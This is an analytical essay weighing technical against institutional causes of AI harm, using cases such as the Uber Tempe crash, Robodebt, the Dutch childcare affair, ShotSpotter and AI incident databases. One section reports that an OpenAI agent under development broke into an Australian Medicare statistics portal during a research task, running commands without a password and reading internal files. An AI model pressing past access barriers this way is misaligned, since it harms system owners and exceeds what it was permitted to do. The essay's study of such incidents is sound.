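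Some people who could see a system's error are deterred from acting on it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker tells doctors to treat the score as information, not as a decision. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. These laws make it risky to overrule the score, so doctors who fear losing their licences follow it closely, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine they need.

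Elish's idea describes where blame tends to fall, but operators can still be at fault. The person supervising the Uber test car was looking at a phone. To show that blame is misplaced, an investigator has to establish what the operator could realistically have noticed and done.

### Systems that do what their buyers want

Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for damage done by a system that functions as intended, without misuse or attack, in a setting where it has bad side effects. One example is the software Starbucks used to schedule staff, which predicted how busy each shop would be and assigned shifts to match. This saved the company money, but workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically, so they could not plan their lives or count on an income.

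A technical researcher could correctly say that the software had the wrong objective, since nothing in it represented the workers' need for stable hours. Starbucks could have added a penalty for late changes. But the objective left out the interests of people who had no say in the software's design, whereas the mistake with medical costs and illness was one of measurement. A law requiring two weeks' notice of shifts would have protected the workers even if the software's predictions had stayed the same.

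Better measurements come from Chicago, where the police introduced ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector, in 12 of the city's 22 districts between January 2017 and May 2018. ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and streetlights and a machine-learning model to pick out possible shots. Company staff review each detection before alerting the police. In a draft paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimate that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, which took up about 75 hours of officers' time. Each alert had the same priority as the most urgent emergency calls.

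Because the districts got the detector at different times or not at all, the researchers could compare changes in response times in districts that had it with changes over the same period in districts that did not. The published version, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026), reports that for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and an arrest was 9% less likely. The draft puts the delays at roughly one minute to dispatch and two minutes to arrival. It also found larger delays on days with fewer officers on duty and at hours with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts were taking up officers' time. It found no significant change in gun arrests or in the number of victims.

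The finding about dispatch times is firmer than the one about arrival times, because the dispatch data were complete and about 45% of the arrival times were missing. Districts also got the detector at about the same time as new police intelligence centres, and the most violent districts got it first. The comparison is valid only if response times in the different districts would otherwise have followed similar trends.

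Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. The University of Chicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then responded 4.2 minutes faster to urgent calls not involving gunshots in areas that had had sensors. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objects that this compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when police are less busy, and that response times in areas without sensors improved by about half as much. The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which avoids the seasonal problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is consistent with the earlier study but can't confirm it. The analysis's author told city politicians that he had not meant to "establish definitive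 causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

The detector could cause these delays even when it worked correctly, because an officer sent to a real shooting is just as unavailable as one sent to a firework. A more accurate model would still have saved officers' time if many alerts were false. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* says that few alerts are demonstrably wrong, but that police often find no evidence of a shot, whether or not someone fired one. The city could also have reduced the delays without changing the detector, by hiring more officers or ranking alerts below other urgent calls. But the alerts brought officers to shootings sooner and led them to more evidence, and the city had to weigh these benefits against slower help for everyone else.

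### The right to decide

Other critics object to some uses of AI even when the organisation has plenty of staff and good intentions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, concerns software that predicts what a person will do as the basis for a decision about them, such as the risk scores used in court. It lists seven flaws that tend to recur in such software. Some are technical, such as poor proxies and distribution shift, but others would remain in a well-built model. Even with a good prediction that a defendant will miss court, the judge still doesn't know whether detention, a reminder or a bus ticket would work best. Fair appeals also require staff who can look into individual cases, which uses up much of the saving that made the software attractive.

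Organisations usually justify these systems by their accuracy and efficiency. The paper concludes that if the flaws undermine both, an organisation no longer has a legitimate reason to let software decide. It argues that developers and buyers should have to answer these criticisms, rather than the people affected having to prove harm.

Human judges, like risk scores, are inaccurate and hard to challenge. Topper and Ferrazares, who criticize the gunfire detector, cite research by Kleinberg and colleagues that found benefits from algorithmic bail decisions. Serious flaws in a risk score are therefore not enough reason to reject it. A court also needs to compare it with whatever would replace it, including options that involve no prediction.

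Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, arguing that talk of "misaligned" AI as a danger to be controlled helps developers and deployers evade accountability. This is plausible, since a company can present a harmful output as an unsolved scientific problem when it also resulted from a decision to release a product. But their study reviewed 94 research papers, finding that most did not define human values, and did not examine whether any company had escaped blame in this way. Blaming the model can also have the opposite effect, because a maker can be liable for a defective product. The families suing OpenAI and Character.AI say that the chatbots themselves were defective.

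### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, warns against assuming that AI systems mostly work and do harm because of how people use them, an impression the Starbucks and Chicago cases could give. Some products are designed for impossible tasks, such as reading a person's criminal tendencies from their face. Others contain engineering mistakes, break down in use, or do less than their sellers claim. Critics who assume that such a product works may repeat the seller's advertising. Hoffmann similarly concludes that organisations keep deploying AI for tasks it can't yet do reliably.

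Arkansas's use of an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive is a difficult case for institutional accounts that treat malfunctions as a side issue, but it gives the technical account little support either. According to Hoffmann, the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. People whose needs had not changed lost many hours of care. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

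The harm began with errors in the software, and correcting them would have restored the right number of hours. It lasted because nobody with the power to investigate took the complaints seriously. For cases like this, Raji, Kumar and colleagues favour the tools governments already use on faulty goods, such as consumer protection and product liability. These tools put pressure on institutions to get technical faults found and fixed.

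### Hindsight

Almost every organisation has tight deadlines, ignored warnings and managers who worry about money. An investigator who starts from an accident will find some of these, and would probably have found them without the accident. Kroll and colleagues answer that in the disasters they review, people knew about the hazards beforehand. Engineers warned NASA about launching in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed its exposure to rising interest rates about two and a half years before it collapsed, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model.

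This shows that investigators did not invent the warnings afterwards, but not how reliable the warnings were at the time, because engineers also raise concerns about projects that turn out well. Estimating how much an ignored warning raises the risk of disaster would require counting the warnings that organisations ignored without consequence, which a collection of disasters doesn't include.

Technical explanations can have the same problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that if any harmful result counts as proof that an AI system was misaligned, misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test the explanation. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what a person could have known beforehand. The Chicago study is less open to the charge of hindsight than most institutional explanations because it compared districts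 with and without the detector and did not start from a tragedy.

### Prediction

Incentives and haste are present at nearly every AI company, so they can't explain why one product hurts people and another doesn't. A technical account can be more specific. For example, an engineer who has edited the lactate orders in a set of charts can predict which patients a sepsis alert is likely to miss. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the remedies, since it is still an open research question whether documenting models and datasets reduces risk.

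Institutional accounts make better predictions when they concern something countable. Chicago had tried gunfire sensors in small areas before the rollout, so the police could have estimated how many alerts to expect, how long each would take and how many officers would attend. They could have multiplied those numbers and compared the result with the number of officers on duty, which would have given them a rough warning of slower responses to other calls. A hospital could do the same before buying a sepsis alert, using the number of alerts per shift and the number of nurses. Managers would find out whether the ward could cope with the alerts, but not that the model had learned to issue them only after a doctor's order.

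## What did inquiries find in major cases?

Official inquiries can often obtain evidence that outside researchers never see, such as a car's sensor logs or a government department's internal emails. They have examined a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, two government campaigns that wrongly pursued people for benefit debts, and an AI agent that broke into a government health portal. The car and the agent were still under development, so neither was strictly a deployed system, but both could affect people who had not agreed to be in a test.

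### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

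| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
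| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it; software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The software detected the woman early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she was walking across the road.

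Uber's engineers had also not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it, but assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people stepping into the road.

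When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber designed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

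The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard from the moment the software detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. That figure assumes the car reaches full braking instantly, which no car can do, and Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. The impact speed would therefore have been higher, but braking early would still have made the collision less severe.

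Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

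The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made the operator's lapse more likely. About five months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the ones they checked between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The board also cited research showing that people get worse at monitoring automation as it becomes more reliable.

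### What the safety board named as the cause

The board determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the driving software, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures to keep them attentive, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

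The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and used the phrase "inadequate safety culture" to explain the contributing factors at Uber. Raji and Dobbe instead write that the board declared this culture to be the official cause. Their error does not undermine their wider claim that official reports rarely blame a malfunction. However, the board put one employee's conduct first, and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is a reason to be wary of explaining the crash by that conduct alone. The board says that it does not assign fault or blame.

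No one has shown that a learned shortcut contributed to the crash. The classifier may have struggled because few people in its training data were pushing bicycles, but that is speculation. Much of the failure came from engineers' rules about crosswalks, earlier positions and braking. The crosswalk rule resembled a shortcut, since it would work for most pedestrians and fail for those who crossed elsewhere, but it was designed rather than learned from data.

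### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful control case because it involved no machine learning. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year.

The scheme relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The scheme spread a person's recorded income evenly over the period, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

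Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging her annual income gives $1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of $5,850 that she does not owe.

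The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes steady earnings. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry into the scheme explained in The Conversation that this assumption was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not match. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

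The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It did not collect every debt. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

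The Australian government had many chances to stop the Robodebt scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that many tribunal decisions had rejected averaging in individual cases. The commission heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

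Robodebt used averaged income in place of actual income. This fault was much like a bad proxy in a learned model, although Robodebt used only a simple formula. Such a formula can therefore do the same kind of damage as a learned model if an organisation applies it to hundreds of thousands of people and ignores their objections. Technique still mattered in this case, because the false debts came from a bad method of calculation.

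### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare allowance affair involved a learned model, but the model was only part of it. The Dutch tax authority pays parents the allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications its staff should examine. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

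In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. To qualify, a non-Dutch parent had to be living in the country lawfully, but the tax authority could have checked that directly without scoring everyone's citizenship. The regulator also found that officials had used nationality when investigating suspected organised fraud, something they could do without a model. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

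Nationality may have been a shortcut. If staff had examined foreign parents more often or more harshly, they would have recorded more errors among them, and the model would have learned to repeat the pattern. The fault would then lie partly in the labels, as it may have with the toxicity scorer Perspective. If foreign parents did make more mistakes on the forms, citizenship would have helped predict errors, but using it would still have been discriminatory. The regulator did not have to decide between these explanations to find that the authority had broken the law.

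Most of the harm came from what happened after an application was selected. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare bill, the authority would demand the whole €9,000 back. Over three years, the debt could reach €27,000. If officials decided that she had been grossly negligent, they also refused her a payment plan. Some families lost their homes. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to ask for a proportionate amount.

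Many parents came under suspicion without a high risk score. In the case that first exposed the affair, the authority stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents because it suspected fraud at the childminding agency they used, so a model that scored each parent accurately would not have protected them.

In its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the parliament that had passed such a strict law and the courts that had upheld it, as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

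The model and its use of nationality help explain whom the authority checked, and the recovery rule explains why a small mistake could ruin a family. Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer, but a parent who could not account for €300 would still have owed €9,000.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was developing broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is a language model that can act by itself, such as by browsing the web and running programs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

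The agent's task was to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

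OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept its access. This account comes from the company responsible. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent may have affected three other government systems. The known direct harm is much smaller than in the other three cases.

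The warning took a long time to arrive:

- By August 12, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally. The team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- On September 10, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public.
- On September 11, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff noticed it in a daily check of the inbox.
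- On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
- It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

The first delay may reflect how hard it is to find one break-in among billions of runs. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and still waited four weeks before emailing a public inbox.

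Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents like this one. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include considering whether to require AI companies to report safety incidents by a deadline. According to Bot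 Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), they also include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm.

Nobody told the agent to break in, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense. The agent behaved like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-carrying robot, which has no reason to avoid the vase in its path. The agent had a goal, and apparently neither its instructions nor its training gave enough weight to some data being off limits. That would be a fault in the objective. But it is unclear whether OpenAI's training had rewarded this kind of persistence, and running an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards is also an institutional decision.

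### Which harms a better model would have prevented

The but-for test gives different answers in the four cases.

| Case | Learned model involved? | Shortcut or proxy? | With a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Yes | No learned shortcut shown | The woman would probably have lived |
| Robodebt | No | Averaged income stood in for actual income | No model to improve, but a correct calculation would have prevented the false debts |
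| Dutch benefits | Yes | Nationality may have been a shortcut | Fairer checks, but much the same ruinous debts |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Possibly a fault in the objective | No break-in |

The evidence is most direct for the Uber crash. Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, six months after the woman's death. That version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the road, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber had by then changed the software to allow for people crossing between junctions, remember an object's earlier positions, and brake without a pause. Its engineers knew which crash they were simulating, so the result reveals little about how the software would have handled other unusual situations. But together with Volvo's simulations and the track test, it makes a strong case that better technology would have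 saved her.

An attentive operator would probably have saved her too. The crash therefore had both a technical and a human cause, and both were necessary, although the NTSB named only one as the probable cause. Some of the technical faults were also management decisions. Uber could have kept Volvo's emergency braking on, without inventing a better model, by solving the radar problem before testing on public roads. It solved that problem after the crash.

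In the Medicare case, a better agent would have stopped when it reached a barrier, and OpenAI would have had nothing to disclose. The four-week wait still matters because a similar delay after a more serious breach could do far more damage. Services Australia could also have prevented this break-in by fixing the weakness in its portal beforehand, though an agent that kept looking for data might then have tried elsewhere, as this one had already done once.

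The two benefits cases give more support to the institutional account. In both, the state presumed that people owed money and made it hard for them to prove otherwise. But a better calculation would have helped Robodebt's victims much more than a better risk score would have helped Dutch parents, because Robodebt's formula produced the debts. The Dutch model only helped select people for a process that was harsh to everyone who entered it.

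### What inquiries are asked to examine

None of these inquiries named a faulty model as the main cause, partly because of what each was set up to do. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* called for a review of "Australian Government arrangements", and most of the resulting document covers reporting duties, criminal law and coordination between agencies. About two of its more than 30 pages describe what happened. A review with that remit was likely to find that the government's arrangements needed improvement.

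The NTSB had a wider remit and examined the driving software in detail, but it can only make recommendations to people and organisations. It made six, to a federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state officials and Uber. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. It recommended no changes to the software, though Uber had already made several. In its conclusions, the board described even the failure to recognise the pedestrian as something that Uber "did not adequately manage".

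The Dutch affair shows most clearly how an inquiry's remit affects its findings. The data protection authority, which polices the use of personal data, found unlawful use of nationality. The parliamentary committee, which examined what ministers and officials knew and did, found failures by ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. Both were right, but each report on its own gives a different account of what went wrong.

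Later research can inherit the same slant. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* reanalyses the Uber crash and sorts its causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The study looked for social and organisational sources of risk, using published investigation reports. Readers therefore can't infer how much the technology contributed from the fact that only one of the five groups is technological.

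An inquiry's remit doesn't make its findings wrong. Holmes started with the faulty method, and the evidence led her to the institution. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme, but was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

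Inquiries can also test some causes better than others. Uber and Volvo could rerun the crash with different software to see whether the car stopped, but nobody could rerun it with a second employee in the car or with supervisors who watched the recordings. The NTSB had good reasons to think both changes would have made the road test safer, but it had to rely on judgement and research into how people monitor machines. The evidence that a repair would have worked was therefore stronger for the software than for the safety culture, even though the board's recommendations all concerned oversight and management.

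## What share of recorded harms is technical, and can such a share be measured?

An inquiry can explain one case in detail, but Robodebt and the Uber crash led to inquiries because they were exceptional. To find out what usually goes wrong, researchers take AI incidents from public databases and sort them by cause. The best-known database is the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit has compiled since 2020, mostly from news reports. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026.

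Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that editors add an event only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI system, though the system need not be the main cause. They add that an entry does not prove a technical defect. The database includes Robodebt, for example, which involved no machine learning. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure how many harms are technical, and someone has to read the entries and classify them.

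### Three counts of causes

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted a random sample of 200 incidents into six mechanisms. Three involve intentional harm, in which someone builds a harmful AI system, misuses a harmless one, or attacks an AI system. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which a working system causes when it is used in the wrong setting.

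*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents from this database and a similar one called AIAAIC. All involved generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents that harmed or endangered children, most of them from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries.

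| Sample | Causes allowed per incident | Closest to a technical failure | Other large categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 incidents of all kinds | Several | AI failure: 89 | Misuse or a harmful design, unclear which: 48 |
| 499 generative AI incidents | Several | Development and evaluation: 118; design: 112 | Use: 301, including 198 malicious |
| 1,331 incidents involving children | One | Model behaviour: 196 | Human, organisational and deployment failures: 779; misuse: 297; privacy and data handling: 59 |

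AI failure was the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample, accounting for 45% of incidents. Model behaviour accounted for only 15% of the incidents involving children. Li and colleagues conclude that non-technical measures, such as disclosure rules and teaching people about AI, deserve priority.

### Why the counts disagree

The samples contain different kinds of system. The database Hoffmann used includes dozens of incidents with partly automated cars and at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Such systems usually hurt people by making errors. A generative model can also hurt people when it works well, for example by giving a fraudster a convincing imitation of someone's voice. Most of the malicious use that Li and colleagues found involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people.

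Deliberate misuse fits neither the technical nor the institutional account well. Without the 198 malicious cases, 103 incidents with use-related failures remain, slightly fewer than the 118 with development and evaluation failures. Some of those 118 also involved misuse, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The large total for "use" therefore mostly reflects how often news reports about generative AI are about fraudsters, harassers and propagandists, and is weak evidence that institutions fail more often than models.

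The categories also have misleading names. Of the 112 design-related incidents, 86 concerned how companies gathered and used data, such as training a model on people's work without permission, although "design" sounds technical. Up to 230 of the 499 incidents (46%) had a technical failure if those 86 count as technical, and at most 146 (29%) did if they don't.

A similar problem affects the largest single cause in the children's study, "violation of contextual norms", with 398 incidents. Jiao and colleagues group it with organisational failures. One of their examples is Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. One could blame the company for offering it to children or the model for what it wrote. Li and colleagues define a similarly named category, "failure to comply with contextual norms", by outputs such as gibberish and count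 it as a development failure. Moving all 398 incidents to the model's side would raise its share of the children's incidents from 15% to 45% and cut the organisational share from 59% to 29%. Many of these incidents probably don't belong on the model's side, but the shares clearly depend on how researchers classify this one category.

Both teams also looked for the failure closest to the harm in the chain of events. At a school near Baltimore, weapon-detection software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They noted that the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but their totals do not include the missing check. Under the same rule, a deepfake counts as the user's failure, not that of the company that released the tool without restrictions. In 2019,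 Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this focus on the cause closest to the harm.

Even careful coders disagree about causes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Jiao and colleagues' coders reached 0.67 for the type of failure. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call these findings provisional. The two distinctions the coders found hardest, such as that between malicious and merely improper use, were both within a single group, so many of their disagreements would not change the totals in the table. Part of the disagreement comes from the source material. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable.

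### Counting what could have stopped the harm

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used the same database to study what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system. He had two language models from rival companies independently code 1,400 incidents, and resolved their disagreements by rules set beforehand. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing interrupted the harm. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, nobody had the means to stop it. He classified the missing means as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

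How strongly this result supports the institutional account depends on the kind of harm. Technology was missing in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm. The overall result also depends on Perez's decision to code deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads through online platforms as legal gaps. He did so because the main thing missing was a duty on someone to act, although he also recorded that no reliable technology exists for screening such content in advance. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 cases would make the two totals equal. Perez could not report how often the two models agreed on the legal or technical label. They agreed only about 60% of the time on the broader question of whether anyone could have stopped the harm.

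A missing remedy is also different from a cause. Hoffmann cites COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, as an AI failure because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Perez uses it to illustrate a legal gap, because American courts had no system for reviewing or withdrawing it. Likewise, he classifies the fatal Tesla crash as a technical gap, whereas Raji and Dobbe used it to support an institutional account. These classifications are compatible because they answer different questions, but for the same reason, adding them up as "technical" and "social" harms gives a meaningless total.

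Counting who accepted responsibility would not help either. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents, 48 of which had reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses. About 3% of those reports were official statements from the developer or the organisation using the system. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers did. When companies commented, they often blamed someone else. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert that made more errors than advertised said its customers could have tailored it to their own practice.

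Incidents with an obvious company to blame were not more likely to draw a response. One organisation both built and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which provoked demands for new laws because nobody could be held to account. With only 48 cases, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that public reaction is a poor guide to what went wrong.

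### What never becomes an incident

The databases depend on what journalists report and volunteers submit. Hoffmann expects them to contain too many attention-grabbing cases of misuse and too few integration harms. Richards and colleagues also warn that the number of entries about police technology, including the gunfire detector ShotSpotter, may reflect the efforts of a few editors who submitted many of the reports.

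Slow harms rarely appear in incident records, because an incident is supposed to be an event. Hoffmann mentions students who rely on AI so much that they don't learn, and companion chatbots that damage people's relationships. Jiao and colleagues think children's growing dependence on chatbots is undercounted for the same reason. A feed that makes its readers slightly more hostile each month would not produce an incident on any particular day.

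Many technical failures are just as hard to see. If a sepsis alert misses a patient and her family never learns that the hospital used one, the press won't report the case. Researchers found the racial gap in the care-management algorithm because they had obtained its scores. Press coverage therefore leaves out both institutional and technical harms, and there is no good way to tell which it leaves out more.

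*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests that, because so many harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That may be right for the number of harms, but it doesn't help measure the share that is technical. If reporters miss half of all technical harms and nine-tenths of institutional ones, both totals are still lower bounds, but the recorded technical share is much too high.

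The rule for near misses adds a smaller bias. If a robot behaves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore records some harms that people prevented but few that built-in safeguards prevented, which makes technical safety measures look less useful than they are.

There is also no agreed unit for counting. Robodebt, which affected more than 400,000 people, counts as one incident, as does a security robot bruising a small child in a shopping mall. COMPAS has two entries, one for the software and one for its maker's risk models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread over many people. A share of incidents can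 therefore differ greatly from a share of the people harmed.

Neither Hoffmann nor Li and colleagues uses a category for shortcuts. Hoffmann's "AI failure" includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. It would cover a melanoma classifier that reacts to ink, but also the Arkansas home-care algorithm, which miscalculated people's hours. The closest category in Li and colleagues' study is poor-quality training data, with 25 incidents, and that includes data that accurately reflect society's prejudices. Hoffmann's count of 89 AI failures is therefore not an estimate of how often shortcuts hurt people.

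Adding a category would not be enough, because a news report seldom contains the evidence a coder would need, such as photographs of the same moles with and without ink. One existing scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, lists technical causes and lets coders mark each as known or only potential. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any classification to the whole AI Incident Database.

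### Ten thousand claimants

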